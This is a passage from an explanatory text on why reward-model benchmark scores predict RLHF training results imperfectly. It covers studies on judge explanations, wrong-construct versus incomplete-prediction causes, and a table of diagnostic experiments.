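Lai and colleagues provide more convincing evidence from a controlled comparison. They trained one 8B judge only to choose the right answer and another to choose it with a sound explanation. Although the judges' accuracy differed by no more than 0.6 points on all three benchmarks, the assistant trained with the second judge averaged 59.7 across eight tests, compared with 57.6 for the assistant trained with the first and 53.9 before training. The gap was similar with a larger pair of judges.

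The soundness measure has validity problems of its own. Gemini 3 Pro wrote or compiled the reference explanations, judged whether other explanations matched them, and scored highest on soundness of all the models tested. Some explanations it rejected may have been reasonable alternatives. A judge's written explanation may also differ from what determined its choice. Even so, the explanations carried information about the training results that the labels did not.

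### Wrong construct or incomplete prediction

Benchmark scores may correlate weakly with training results because the benchmark measures the wrong construct, for example by rewarding a recognizable format when the developer wants correct answers. Or the benchmark may measure the right construct, but training also depends on other things, such as reward variance or lineage. Better labels would help only in the first case. Noise in the scores or the results would also weaken the correlation, so a developer should estimate the noise before looking for either cause.

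These experiments would help to tell the two apart:

| Experiment | If the benchmark measures the wrong construct | If training depends on more |
|---|---|---|
| Use the reward models only to select answers | Prediction stays weak | Prediction becomes strong |
| Keep the trained assistants and score the reward models on a benchmark with better labels | Prediction improves | Prediction hardly changes |
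| Use the same reward models to train a different assistant | Their order stays the same | Their order changes |
| Change the gaps between scores without changing their order | Training results stay the same | Training results change |

Existing studies point to both causes. Wen and colleagues used the same true reward to label the benchmark and grade the outcome, so the benchmark measured the right construct by design. Its scores still predicted outcomes imperfectly, and they did so less well for PPO than for best-of-N. The results for the Llama-based reward models suggest the same thing, since a benchmark that measured the wrong construct would not have ranked them so accurately for selecting answers.

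Frick and colleagues provide evidence of a construct problem. They tested every benchmark against the same nine trained assistants and the same votes on them, so differences in training can't explain why human votes predicted the assistants' ratings so much better than RewardBench did. RewardBench was a poor measure of what Arena visitors wanted, though it may still measure correctness well.

The two judges in *R-Align* also suggest a construct problem that better labels alone wouldn't fix. A preference for lists and a preference for sympathy can lead to the same correct choices until training produces answers with only one of these qualities. A benchmark could reveal the difference before training by including such answers, as RM-Bench does for style.

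A developer can also look for the cause during training by having experts compare pairs of the assistant's latest answers at several points, without knowing the reward model's scores. If the reward model agrees with the experts less and less, it is rewarding something other than what they value, and the benchmark failed to detect this. If it keeps agreeing with them but the assistant hardly improves, the developer should examine the spread of the scores and the training setup before blaming the benchmark's labels.
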